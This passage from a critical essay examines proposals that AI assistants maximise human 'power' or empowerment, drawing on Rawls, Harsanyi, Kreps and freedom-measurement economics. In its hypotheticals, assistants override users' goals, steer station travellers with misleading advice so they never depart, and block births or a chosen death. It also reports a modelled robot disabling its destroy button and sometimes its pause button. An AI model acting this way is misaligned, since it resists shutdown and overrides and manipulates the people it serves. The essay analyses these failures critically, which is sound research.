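Withdrawing Nadia from the course is better for nine of her ten possible goals, so the average and the majority both favour it, and both are misleading. An action can also raise the average while making most goals harder to achieve. Suppose three goals are equally likely to be hers, and she has a 40 per cent chance of achieving each. An action that makes one of them certain and cuts the other two to 30 per cent raises the average to about 53 per cent, but the median, the middle value when the chances are put in order, falls from 40 per cent to 30.

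Turner and colleagues describe a detour to the north that works in the same way. It raises POWER but is the wrong step for most random goals. They explain that POWER depends on the mean, while the share of goals for which a step is best behaves more like a median. The detour's whole gain in POWER, 1/12, comes from the third of goals for which the extra place in the north is the best. Those goals gain 1/4 on average, and the other two thirds lose a little because of the delay. They also prove that an action can tend to seek more POWER across reshuffled goals of every kind without tending to be the best action, so the problem isn't limited to random rewards.

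Over a long horizon the delay makes very little difference, so most people would accept the detour. The average looks like a worse guide when some people lose a lot, as a would-be midwife does. Going by the majority instead wouldn't protect her, because she is outvoted nine to one and a count of goals doesn't measure how much each person loses.

### A measure that favours uneven chances

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure of individual power from a set of rules. One rule, "reliability preference", requires power to increase whenever some chance of success moves from a goal that is harder to achieve to an easier one. This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard rule in the economics of inequality, under which a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as it doesn't put the poorer one ahead.

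Suppose a person has a 50 per cent chance of achieving each of two possible goals. With the favoured exponent, ζ = 2, the measure depends on the squares of these chances, which add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If an assistant changes the chances to 90 and 10 per cent, the squares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and measured power rises by about 0.7 bits, although the average chance is still 50 per cent. If the person wants the second goal, her chance of achieving it has fallen by four fifths even though her measured power has risen. An exponent closer to 1 would shrink this effect, but no exponent that satisfies the rule removes it.

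The rule does reflect a real advantage of guaranteed outcomes over coin tosses. Suppose Nadia can choose between two tosses, one that would give her either a café or a farm and one that would give her either a boat or a bookshop. Whichever of the four she wants, she can choose a toss that gives her a 50 per cent chance of it, and her power is zero bits. If she can instead have the café or the bookshop for certain, but not the farm or the boat, her power is 1 bit. She can plan around a guaranteed outcome, so she is better off if she would be happy with either a café or a bookshop, but not if she wants only the farm.

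In the midwifery case, Nadia's measured power rises from 1.6 to 2.9 bits when the assistant withdraws her. The preference for reliability only partly explains this rise. A designer could drop that preference and set ζ to 1/2, which would score a 50% chance at each of two goals above a 90% chance at one and a 10% chance at the other. Withdrawing her would still raise the score, because the gains on nine goals would outweigh the loss on one.

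### Choosing in ignorance

A defender can say that the assistant was right to withdraw Nadia, given what it knew. If all ten goals are equally likely, her chance of getting what she wants is, as far as the assistant can tell, the average across them. Withdrawing her raises that chance from 54 to 82 per cent. Leaving her on the course would serve her better if she has one particular goal, but worse if she has any of the nine others, each of which is just as likely.

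John Rawls made a similar argument in political philosophy. He asked what principles of justice people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about the world but not who they are in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil also hides their conceptions of the good, roughly what they want out of life. They therefore don't know their own goals, just as the assistant doesn't know Nadia's.

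The economist John Harsanyi used the same device in the 1950s, before Rawls, and drew a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that someone with an equal chance of being any member of a society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, where utility means how well a person's life goes by their own preferences.

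Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid the problem by refusing to assign probabilities. Suppose you can have either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Taking the first bet means acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance, and taking the second means acting as if the chance is even or worse. The same is true of Nadia's assistant. If midwifery has probability *p*, withdrawing her changes her chance of getting what she wants by

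0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.8*p*,

which is positive when *p* is below one third. An assistant that leaves her on the course is acting as if the probability is at least that high, whether or not it ever calculates one.

Rawls preferred the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. The goal Nadia is least likely to achieve has a 50 per cent chance if she stays and 10 per cent if she goes, so under this rule she stays. Rawls thought maximin made sense for a grave choice that can't be undone, when the guaranteed minimum is good enough to live with and the alternatives could be unbearable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to buying insurance, which people do without being especially timid.

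Harsanyi replies that maximin is absurd as a general rule. Someone living in New York who is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to turn down the Chicago job because the plane might crash. Maximin also can't help an assistant choose between options when its list of goals is wide. Any such list contains goals that Nadia can't achieve whatever happens, so her worst chance is zero under every option. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem because they require that adding an unreachable goal to the list doesn't change power.

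So the average is a better rule than maximin for an assistant that doesn't know the person's goal, at least when it can reverse its mistakes. Rawls's worry still applies to irreversible actions, such as giving up the last place on a course. People often defend averages by saying that gains and losses even out over many decisions. This is less likely for a goal Nadia has had for years than for her lunches, since she wants different lunches on different days. If the assistant keeps finding that her course money would do more for the other nine goals, she loses out each time.

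Harsanyi gives two grounds for treating everyone's position as equally likely, and only the first applies to the assistant. The first is the principle of indifference, and the second is the moral principle that everybody's interests count the same. The moral principle applies to a society because all its people exist, and some of them receive the benefits that make up a high average. Nadia has only one of the ten goals on the assistant's list, so leaving out the café she doesn't want would not be unfair to anyone. The assistant should give the other nine goals weight only because it doesn't know which goal is hers.

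### How little evidence it takes

An assistant usually knows something about a person's goals, and here it knows that Nadia has spent years training to be a midwife. Starting from equal weights, the odds that midwifery is her goal are 1 to 9. Withdrawing her from the course stops being a good bet once the odds reach 1 to 2, a probability of one third. To reach that point, the assistant needs only evidence that is 4.5 times as likely if she wants to be a midwife as if she wants something else. Nearly finishing the course is surely stronger evidence than that, and a few evenings spent reading job adverts for midwives might be enough.

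People put time and money into what they want, so a goal that someone has had for a while tends to be easier for her to reach than the alternatives. If she has a 90 per cent chance of reaching one goal and a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of nine others, the difference is evidence that the first is the one she wants. In many trades, an assistant that ignores this evidence will take resources from the most advanced goal to help the rest, and it will have the most to take from people who have worked hardest for one thing.

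The clue can mislead. Nadia might have enrolled to please her parents, or a goal might be easy to reach only because she inherited a house in the right place. An assistant would have to weigh such explanations and might well get them wrong. But weighting the goals equally is also a judgement about the explanations, and a strange one, since it implies that years spent on a course are no evidence of what a person wants.

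The average also leaves out how much each goal would matter to her. Harsanyi's utilities include this, which he infers from the risks people take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning $1,000 as about losing $5. Even when all ten goals are equally likely, withdrawing Nadia is a bad bet if she would care more than 4.5 times as much about being a midwife, if she wanted that, as about any of the other nine goals, if she wanted that instead.

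### A population instead of one person

A goal distribution can also describe many people who want different things. Suppose a million people use the same assistant, and each of the ten goals belongs to 100,000 of them. If a new default setting changes their chances as the withdrawal changed Nadia's, the number who get what they want rises from 540,000 to 820,000, but among the 100,000 who have the first goal, it falls from 90,000 to 10,000.

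The average now measures real successes, and 280,000 extra ones are a serious point in favour of the new setting. But the setting still doesn't serve people regardless of what they want, because it leaves a tenth of them much worse off.

Some would accept that trade-off. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Harsanyi argues that the healthy patient should have it because it will do that patient much more good. Under Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first, the other patient would get it. But the doctor has to disappoint somebody, whereas software can have different settings for different people. If the assistant found out who had the first goal and left those users' settings alone, 900,000 people would get what they want, 80,000 more than if it ignored people's actual goals. So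 this is better even for someone who cares only about the average.

Harsanyi would have to agree that people's actual goals matter. He says that to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, you have to consider whether they like fish, not whether you do. Calculating the average he defends therefore requires knowing what people want, which is the information a goal-agnostic assistant does without.

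An average over an assistant's users also omits everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. Its simulations compare an assistant trained to raise one user's effective empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the set-up, the trained assistant left a bystander with less empowerment than the reference assistant did in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments. A designer could have the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment, but that sum can rise while one person's empowerment falls.

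Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this with a formula that is averse to inequality between people:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*).

*I* is each person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 2, cutting one person's power from 1 bit to zero lowers the total no matter how much three others who also had 1 bit gain. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights. They apply the ordinary Pigou–Dalton principle between people but its reverse within one person's list of goals.

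This would give the manager's assistant a strong reason to leave some rooms free, but it would not help the 100,000 users who lose out under the new setting. The assistant doesn't know which user has which goal, so it uses the same list of ten goals for everyone. It therefore misses those users' losses and calculates that each of the million users has gone from 1.6 bits of power to 2.9.

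## How have philosophers and economists judged the same argument?

The idea that some means serve almost any end is much older than the proposal to build it into an AI system. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin lists several philosophers who drew hopeful conclusions from it and contrasts them with Bostrom, who drew an alarming one. On a common reading of Immanuel Kant, everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help one another, because anyone with limited strength and knowledge will sometimes need help, whatever their goals. Rawls based much of his theory of justice on a similar idea, and his critics found faults in it that also affect the case for raising human power. Economists tried to work out how to value a set of options when nobody knows what the person choosing from it will want.

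### Goods for any plan of life

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines primary goods as things "a rational man wants whatever else he wants". Those that depend on social institutions are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth.

Rawls needs these primary goods partly because people behind the veil of ignorance, who don't know their own aims, would otherwise have no basis for preferring one set of social rules to another. If they know they want primary goods, each can look for the rules that promise a good share of them. And since they all want the same goods and know the same facts, they reason alike and have nothing to bargain over.

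Rawls also has to compare people to identify the worst-off group, because his difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit that group. Comparing how satisfied people are would mean judging how well each life is going by that person's own standards, and perhaps how worthwhile those standards are. Rawls instead compares people's shares of primary goods, regardless of what they do with them.

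Even if everyone wants more of every primary good, that doesn't settle which good to give up for another. Rawls puts the basic liberties first, so a society may not trade them for money. To weigh income against positions of authority, he asks which combination a typical member of the worst-off group would rationally prefer, and he admits this relies on intuitive estimates.

Rawls's wording also shifts from every goal to most goals. He writes that with more primary goods, people can "generally be assured of greater success", whatever their ends may be. "Generally" allows for exceptions that "whatever else he wants" rules out. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why the theory needs the stronger version. If some people had aims that conflicted with having more primary goods, and those aims mattered more to them, nobody behind the veil could be sure that seeking a larger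 share was rational, because they might turn out to be one of those people. Kis calls the missing assumption the neutrality of primary goods.

### Lives that the goods don't suit

Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel both argued in 1973 that primary goods are not neutral. According to Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz imagines someone who comes out from behind the veil of ignorance and discovers that she is a socialist. She has helped set up a society based on a preference for more wealth, and she finds it unacceptable. Nagel objected that the idea of primary goods favours individualists over people whose idea of a good life depends on how the members of a society are related to one another. Those people might find themselves committed to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

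Rawls answered part of this. He accepted that some people, perhaps for religious reasons, may turn out not to want more of these goods, but said that nobody would force them to take a larger share. This is the dominance argument about longer menus again. It works well enough for a monk offered a pay rise, but not for Schwartz's socialist, who can give away her own money yet can't opt out of a society where everyone around her is trying to get more.

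Kis describes two societies that protect the same basic rights. In the individualist one, people own things outright, trade with strangers and join or leave associations as they please. In the communalist one, several people have claims on the same land, relatives and neighbours owe each other open-ended help, and people belong for life to groups they were born into. The individualist society probably produces more income, and Rawls thinks that freely chosen associations support self-respect, so it ranks higher when judged by his list of primary goods.

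Suppose Nadia wants to farm her grandparents' land jointly with her cousins, on the old terms. In the individualist society she earns more, but her cousins have sold their shares and moved to the city, and no salary would bring that way of life back. The extra money is still useful to her, but she is worse off because of what she lost in exchange for it, as she was when the app traded away her lunch voucher.

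Kis asks whether people of every outlook would choose the goods on Rawls's list, and whether they would want them in the same proportions. If they wouldn't choose the same goods, the list already favours some ways of life. If they agree on the goods but not the proportions, the people behind the veil of ignorance have no way to decide between a richer society and, say, one where authority is more widely shared.

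### From wants to needs

In a preface written in 1990, Rawls conceded that his account of primary goods was one of the book's serious weaknesses. It had left unclear whether something is a primary good because of human psychology or because of a moral ideal of the person. He now based primary goods on the ideal, defining them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate with one another over a whole life. Such citizens have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Liberty of conscience is a primary good because people need it to develop and use these powers, and it remains one even if some citizens don't care about it.

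In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls doesn't draw up his list of primary goods by surveying what people want, since a survey might find few ends they share. He says it is neither possible nor desirable to help everyone advance their ends whatever those ends are, because some people may want to oppress others. For Rawls, it is enough that the social framework leaves room for a wide range of worthwhile lives. He proposes primary goods only for questions about a society's basic institutions and leaves open whether they are suitable for anything else.

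Rawls gave up the claim that primary goods serve whatever a person wants. The critics didn't show that rights and income are a bad basis for justice between citizens. A government needs one public standard for millions of people, and it can treat someone fairly even if she would have done better under different institutions. An assistant that works for one person can't defend primary goods this way, because its whole purpose is to help her.

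Later philosophers distinguished several meanings of "neutral". Alan Patten proposes neutrality of treatment as an alternative to neutrality of intentions and neutrality of effects. Suppose a government gives every household the same amount of cash. It treats their aims alike and may not intend to favour any of them, but the cash helps someone who wants to collect vintage cars far more than someone who wants to live as a hermit. The argument for raising human power requires neutrality of effects, which is the hardest of the three to achieve.

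### Valuing a menu by your own future tastes

Rawls asked what people would want if they didn't know their aims. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled people who are merely unsure what they will want later. They choose a menu now and pick one item from it later.

Suppose Nadia has to book a restaurant in the morning. One serves only steak, another serves only salmon, and a third serves both. She prefers the steak restaurant to the salmon one, but she likes the third best. If she were certain to order steak, she wouldn't care whether salmon was also available. Her preference for the third makes sense if she doesn't know what she will feel like eating.

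Kreps proved that this explanation is available for anyone whose choices between menus meet two conditions. A menu must never be worse than a shorter menu made from part of it. And if adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them must still make no difference once the menu also contains other things. Such a person acts as if she has a list of possible future tastes and values each menu A by

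Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*) over A,

where *p*(*s*) is the weight she gives to taste *s*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is how well dish *x* would suit her if she had that taste. Suppose Nadia's numbers are as follows.

| Evening mood | Weight | Steak | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Not very hungry | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |

The steak restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 to her, and the salmon restaurant is worth 5.6. A restaurant that serves both is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, because she can order whichever dish suits her mood.

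Kreps's formula has the same structure as POWER, but Nadia's own choices between restaurants determine what goes into the average. If the third restaurant added 40 tripe dishes she wouldn't order in any mood, its value to her would still be 9.2. With the uniform goal distributions common in AI research, those dishes would look like a large gain.

But her choices between menus don't fully reveal her weights. Suppose she gives each mood a weight of 0.5, and that steak scores 12 and salmon 4.8 when she is very hungry, while steak scores 1.6 and salmon 6.4 when she isn't. All three restaurants then have the same values as before. An observer who sees only her bookings can't tell whether she expects to be hungry more often or cares more about her dinner when she is. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes this criticism of models in Kreps's tradition, and tries to separate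 tastes from beliefs by looking at how people's choices between menus change when they receive new information.

Other economists narrowed the gap with richer data. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) enlarged the set of menus a person can choose from, which let them identify her possible tastes, as Kreps could not. Ahn and Sarver combine her choice of menu with what she later picks from it. If Nadia orders salmon on four evenings out of ten when both dishes are available, and she predicts her own tastes correctly, the weight on the second mood must be 0.4. Her choices between menus then show how much each dish matters to her.

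Ahn and Sarver also describe people who overlook some of their future tastes. If it never occurs to Nadia that she might want salmon, she will see no advantage in the third restaurant. A friend who has often eaten with her could value her options better than she does, but only by knowing something about her.

Kreps's theorem shows that a person can reasonably want options without knowing what they will use them for. It doesn't justify the weights an outsider might choose for valuing those options. To find the right weights, the outsider would have to observe the person's choices, and a goal-agnostic assistant is supposed to work without that kind of evidence.

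### Counting options

Some economists wanted to measure how free people are without relying on their tastes. Ryan's lecture slides *Freedom* (2012) explain how they try to rank sets of options by how much freedom of opportunity each offers. The economists write down axioms, which are conditions any such ranking ought to satisfy, and then prove which rankings satisfy them.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, used three axioms:

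1. People with only one option are equally free, whichever option it is.
2. Having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each of these looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which a set with more options always offers more freedom and sets of the same size tie.

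The proof starts with single options. Someone who can travel only by train is as free as someone who can travel only by ferry, because neither has a choice. If both can also travel by bicycle, they are still equally free. Repeating this step with other options shows that any two pairs of options give equal freedom. A train and a ferry together give more freedom than a train alone, so adding a bicycle to both sets shows that three options give more freedom than two. The same reasoning extends to sets of any size.

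Pattanaik and Xu call this rule "naive" and discuss a problem with it. If one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, they are equally free under the rule. If both are then given a red car as well, they are still equally free by the third axiom, although the first can now choose between rail and road and the second can choose only the colour of a car. Counting ignores how different the options are, which is also why it favoured a thousand arrangements of sand over ten kinds of family life.

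In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared counting a person's options with measuring the range they cover. A red car hardly extends the range of someone who already has a blue one. But to use range as a criterion, somebody has to decide which differences between options matter and how much.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticized the first axiom. Suppose one person can get home only by hopping on one leg, and another only by walking normally. Neither has a choice, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. He also argued that a choice between three dreadful things gives someone less freedom than a choice between three excellent ones. In his view, nobody can judge how much freedom people have without considering what they would want to do with it.

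Someone who measures freedom by counting options could answer that the two choices offer equal freedom but that one is worth more. That use of "freedom" is coherent, but it gives up the automatic link between having more freedom and being better off, and the argument for raising people's power depends on that link. On either use of the word, Sen's example shows that the number of options is a poor guide to how much good they do.

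### Preferences a reasonable person might have

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested in 1982 that an option adds to someone's freedom only if a reasonable person might choose it, and Pattanaik and Xu developed a version of this idea in 1998. The preferences that count don't have to belong to the person whose freedom is in question. If a train takes one hour, a bus takes nine and they cost the same, the bus adds nothing to a traveller's freedom, because no reasonable person would choose it.

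This is hard to turn into a rule. One rule would score each menu by the number of its options that at least one reasonable person would rank first. If everyone agrees which of Sen's three dreadful options is the least bad and which of the three excellent options is best, both menus score 1 and still tie. Improving a menu can even lower its score. Two jobs that divide opinion score 2, but adding a third job that everyone would prefer to both lowers the score to 1.

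You could instead put the two menus together and see which one supplies more of the options that reasonable people would rank first. The excellent menu then wins, but this rule can give inconsistent rankings. Suppose Ann can have only a city job that pays £40,000, Bea can have only the same job at £35,000, and Carl can have only a job in a village. Reasonable people disagree about whether the village job is better than either city job, so Carl ties with both Ann and Bea. But everyone prefers Ann's job to Bea's, so Ann has more freedom than Bea, and Carl can't be exactly as free as both. This suggests that some sets of options can't be ranked against each other, as Tarsney found for power.

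Somebody also has to decide which preferences are reasonable. If all of them are, every option is someone's favourite and the rule goes back to counting options. If only a few are, the measure depends on a view about which aims are sensible, which counting was meant to avoid. A person with unusual tastes does badly either way. If Nadia wants to take the nine-hour bus because her father used to drive it, the rule doesn't count the one option she would choose.

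### Freedom as such

The philosopher Ian Carter gives the best defence of valuing freedom without looking at particular options, in *The Independent Value of Freedom* (1995) and the book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). Some freedoms, such as freedom of worship, are valuable because what they allow people to do matters to them. Carter argues that freedom also has "non-specific" value, which doesn't come from the value of any particular thing people are free to do.

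One of his reasons is that nobody knows in advance which freedoms will prove useful. John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek had argued that a society makes more progress if it lets people try many new ideas and ways of living, because nobody can predict which will succeed. Most of those freedoms will lead nowhere, but having a lot of freedom is still valuable, in the way that a large stock of spare parts is valuable to someone who doesn't know what will break.

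If freedom has this kind of value, it makes sense to ask how much of it people have overall. Charles Taylor had argued in 1979 that such totals fail to capture what matters about freedom. Albania's communist government had banned religion, but Albania probably had far fewer traffic lights per head than Britain. Traffic lights stopped British drivers several times a day, whereas many people rarely or never worshipped in public. If you only count the acts that each country's restrictions prevented, Albania might seem the freer country.

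Carter replies that a proper count need not favour Albania, because a government that suppresses religion also has to stop people from meeting, publishing, teaching and travelling. He may well be right about Albania. But his answer depends on how many other acts the ban happens to prevent, whereas most people would object to the ban mainly because religion is important.

Will Kymlicka, one of the philosophers Carter argues against, had already rejected the idea that freedom is valuable for its own sake. He held that people want freedom to pursue projects they value for their own sake. If choosing were valuable in itself, people who chose more often would have better lives. But someone who has married many times doesn't necessarily have a better life than someone who never had a reason to reconsider their first marriage.

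Carter can fairly reply that this example is about using a freedom, while he is defending the value of having it. The happily married person is better off being free to leave. But the obvious reason is that the marriage might go wrong, and then what would help is the specific freedom to divorce.

Carter's argument from ignorance still holds against this criticism, because people often can't tell which of their options they will need. But it only shows what tends to be useful, and it gets weaker as someone learns more about what they want. If Nadia is nearly sure that she wants to be a midwife, other options are worth something to her in case she changes her mind. But neither she nor anyone acting for her can work out from Carter's argument how many of them would make up for losing her place on the course.

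## What happens when people want to spend power, or give it up?

Both main replies to the argument for raising human power depend on differences between possible goals. But an assistant that raises power can fail people even when its list of goals is perfect and its actions affect every goal on the list alike. This is because people mostly want power in order to use it, and using it often leaves them with less.

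Suppose eight people are waiting in a station, and each wants to move to a different one of eight towns. Trains go to all the towns every day, but nobody who leaves can come back or move on. While a traveller waits, she can still bring about any of eight outcomes, which gives her 3 bits of power (log₂ 8). Once she is in a town, she has 0 bits, because only one outcome is left. An assistant scores each traveller's power every day and adds up the scores. Over ten days, someone who leaves after the first day scores 3, and someone who never leaves scores 30. The assistant gets the highest total if nobody leaves, even though all eight want to go.

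For all eight goals, waiting forever is worse than leaving. It is therefore worse for each traveller's actual goal, and worse on average however the goals are distributed.

If the assistant locks the gates, the towns are no longer open and the travellers' power is zero. Heitzig and Potham's measure would register this, because it calculates people's chances from what the assistant is going to do. But the assistant could keep the travellers from leaving without locking anything, by telling them each day that the next day's train will be less crowded. All eight towns stay open as long as the travellers could ignore this advice.

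Effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do, gives a better answer. Travellers who never board have no influence on where they end up, so they score nothing, while those who board score 3 bits. But a one-way trip scores those bits only once. If the trains ran both ways, a traveller who picked a new town at random every morning would score up to 3 bits a day, far more than one who settled in the town she liked.

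### Spending

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner argued that a system that only wants Steiner to be powerful would oppose Steiner's plans, "because I might spend my power on them". Another commenter, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, agreed that such a system would want people to build up savings and never spend them.

Cannell accepts that long-term planning favours saving over spending. He suggests that a designer could match the system's discount rate to the person's, so that it would trade some later wealth for earlier wealth. This doesn't solve the problem, because the system would still be trading options for other options. In the station, waiting one more day adds 3 bits however heavily the assistant discounts the day after.

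He also argues that most of what looks like spending converts one kind of power into another. An evening out with friends turns money into social influence. A tourist trip in a deep-sea submarine, another commenter's example, turns it into knowledge and a good story. Cannell's example of true spending is an expensive meal eaten at home alone. He is right that a bank balance is too narrow a measure of power, and that a broader one would count many purchases as investments. But under that broader measure, an evening with friends would be worth only the options the friendships bring later. If one of the friends is dying, the evening may bring few later options, yet it may still matter more than any other that year.

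Byrnes objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he writes that he likes having money because he has learned that it gets him many other things he likes. On this account, if he could never bring himself to spend the money, he would lose that reason for wanting it.

Having a child is a more serious example, and it comes from researchers who favour maximizing empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that a family with a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason. The paper offers no way to prevent an assistant from doing so. Cannell says that a system that works only for a fixed set of people may try to end reproduction. He expects the problem to shrink if the system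 works for humanity in general, presumably because the children's power would then also count.

How having a child affects total power depends on how the system combines individuals' power. In Heitzig and Potham's formula for total power, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), every extra person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the total. If ξ is 1, two parents with 3 bits each have a total of 2 bits. A newborn with 0 bits lowers the total to −0.3, and it rises only to 1.4 once the child grows up and also has 3 bits. The formula therefore counts every birth as a loss, even before including any options the parents give up. This problem arises in a family of three, although Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics, the study of how to value bringing people into existence, only "in very large contexts".

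### Wanting less power

Some people want less power, and not just to trade it for something else. The commenter who described the encryption box noted that someone may want others to hold power, or may know that power would corrupt their values. Suppose Nadia's aunt founded a clinic and now wants to hand control to the staff. An assistant that measures only the aunt's power would count this as a pure loss.

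Cannell agrees that maximizing one person's empowerment could fail tragically in this way, and again suggests empowering a wider group, though he leaves open how to add up its members' power. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours transfers from stronger people to weaker ones, and doesn't take the aunt's wishes into account. Their robot would therefore help her hand the clinic to staff who have less power than she does, but would resist if she wanted to leave it to a sister who was already richer and better connected.

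People also give up options to bind themselves. Someone may lock away a temptation so that they have more options later, and an assistant with a long horizon could approve of that. But the commenter who mentioned the submarine gives the example of environmental protesters who let others tie them to a tree. If an assistant loosened the ropes, the protesters would have one more option but a much weaker protest. The commenter argues that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and accept its consequences, even if this reduces their empowerment. The commenter also cites an experiment in which an AI co-pilot kept a simulated lunar lander hovering instead of letting it land.

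People might even want to do without the assistant. Heitzig and Potham model a person who has more power when a robot assistant is running than when it isn't, and let the robot decide whether its pause and destroy buttons work. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because using it would permanently reduce the person's power. A working pause button gives the person one extra bit of power by letting them choose whether the robot runs, but their power drops whenever they use it. In a simulation where the person has 100 bits of power with the robot running and 90 without, the robot keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven.

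Even this limit looks too generous, because the proof doesn't use the formula for long-term power that the paper derives. That formula gives much more weight to moments when people have little power. With its two inequality parameters set to 1, the robot would disable the pause button if it expected the person to use it more than about one time in a thousand.

So the robot approves of a pause button that people hardly ever press. Heitzig and Potham expect it to treat dangerous tools similarly, providing them only if it predicts that people will most probably not harm themselves. This rule is sensible for lending someone a chainsaw, which is valuable mostly when used safely, but poor for a pause button, which people need most when they have a reason to press it.

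The hardest case is a considered wish to die. The commenter JenniferRM asked what a system devoted to human empowerment would do if someone had lived a full life for 500 years and then decided to die. Cannell answered that a system working only for that person would always favor keeping them alive, though this might no longer matter if it had already made them powerful enough. A system working for all of humanity might accept the decision, because one death would hardly change total human power. Neither answer depends on the person's reasons for wanting to die. JenniferRM replied that if people have to overpower or bargain with the system to get something they may validly want, the proposal has failed.

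In a later exchange, Cannell argued that this case supports his view, because an ideal AI system would prevent suicide too. He imagines Bob, who is happy until a tumour makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would want someone to step in, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure if he believed in it. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would choose relief from their suffering over death if they could have it.

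The argument is convincing about Bob, and it is a good reason to offer help and protection to people in a similar state. But it depends on what Bob himself would want. Someone with an incurable illness may have said for years, with a clear mind, that they would want an assisted death at a certain point, so considering their wishes could lead to a different answer. Another commenter notes that euthanasia is legal in several countries. A measure of power can't distinguish the two cases, since both people would have no power after death.

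### Does a longer horizon help?

Cannell's main answer to all these objections, apart from the wish to die, is that they concern the short term. Let *V* be how well the world serves a person's values at a given time, and *P* how much power the person has. In symbols, his claim is that as the discount factor γ approaches 1,

the best plan for Σ γᵗ*P*ₜ ≈ the best plan for Σ γᵗ*V*ₜ.

A patient enough planner would do the same things whether it was pursuing power or the person's values. Cannell attributes this to "convergence to empowerment theorems" but doesn't name them.

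The claim is plausible for the early steps of a plan. Suppose Nadia is in the station without the money for a ticket. Whichever town she prefers, she has to earn the fare first. An assistant designed to raise her power would also start there, because with a ticket she could reach any of the eight towns. Her best plan and the assistant's can agree for longer if she gives more weight to the future. If a year's training would double how well off she is in any of the towns, she should train before leaving only if a year's delay reduces the value of being there by less than half. With a yearly discount factor of 0.4 she should leave now, and with 0.9 she should train first, as an assistant designed to increase her money and skills would also advise.

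Once she has trained and bought a ticket, the two plans differ. If each day in her chosen town is worth 1 to her, leaving after *n* days is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ), which is highest when *n* is 0. So she should leave at once for any γ below 1. The plan for power gains 3 bits for each day she waits, so under that plan she stays in the station, also for any γ below 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.9999 makes her lose less by waiting one more day, but the plans still differ on whether she should ever board.

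Existing theorems don't fill this gap. Turner and colleagues show that the best policy for most goals often keeps options open on the way to an outcome, but the policy still goes to that outcome. The long-horizon theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that no loss is permanent, so it doesn't apply to choices like boarding a one-way train.

In some cases the two plans always agree, and the result is worse. Suppose Nadia has £10,000 that grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, and every pound does her as much good as any other. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, money she keeps for another year is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times as much to her as money she spends now, so she should spend it now. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 1.04 times as much, so she does better to wait. But the comparison is the same every year, so if she always acts on it,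 she never spends anything. Her plan then matches the plan for power exactly, and she gets no benefit from the money.

Mortal people avoid this problem because they can't put off spending power forever. Cannell agrees that death limits how far ahead it makes sense for people to plan, but he expects future people to be potentially immortal. The better his claim fits such people, the more he needs to explain when they would ever spend their power.

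Cannell's claim already excludes people who want to die, and it covers only the long-term part of what people want. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he suggests that AI systems use learned human values for the short-term part.

An assistant that does this is no longer fully goal-agnostic. It also needs a date at which the long term begins. The commenter with the submarine example pointed out that too early a cutoff would make the system short-sighted, too late a cutoff would never let people spend their money, and any fixed cutoff would make the system behave oddly around that date.

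A bigger difficulty is that people also spend power on long-term goals. Raising a child takes decades, and Nadia's aunt wants her staff to run the clinic long after she has gone. If the assistant uses learned values only for short-term choices such as dinners and holidays, it will still get in the way of the longest and most important things people give up their options for.

### A robot that asks twice

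Heitzig and Potham's more practical answer is to let people give orders. Their robot may ask for confirmation but will eventually obey, because a person whose orders never took effect couldn't achieve the goals behind them and so would have little power.

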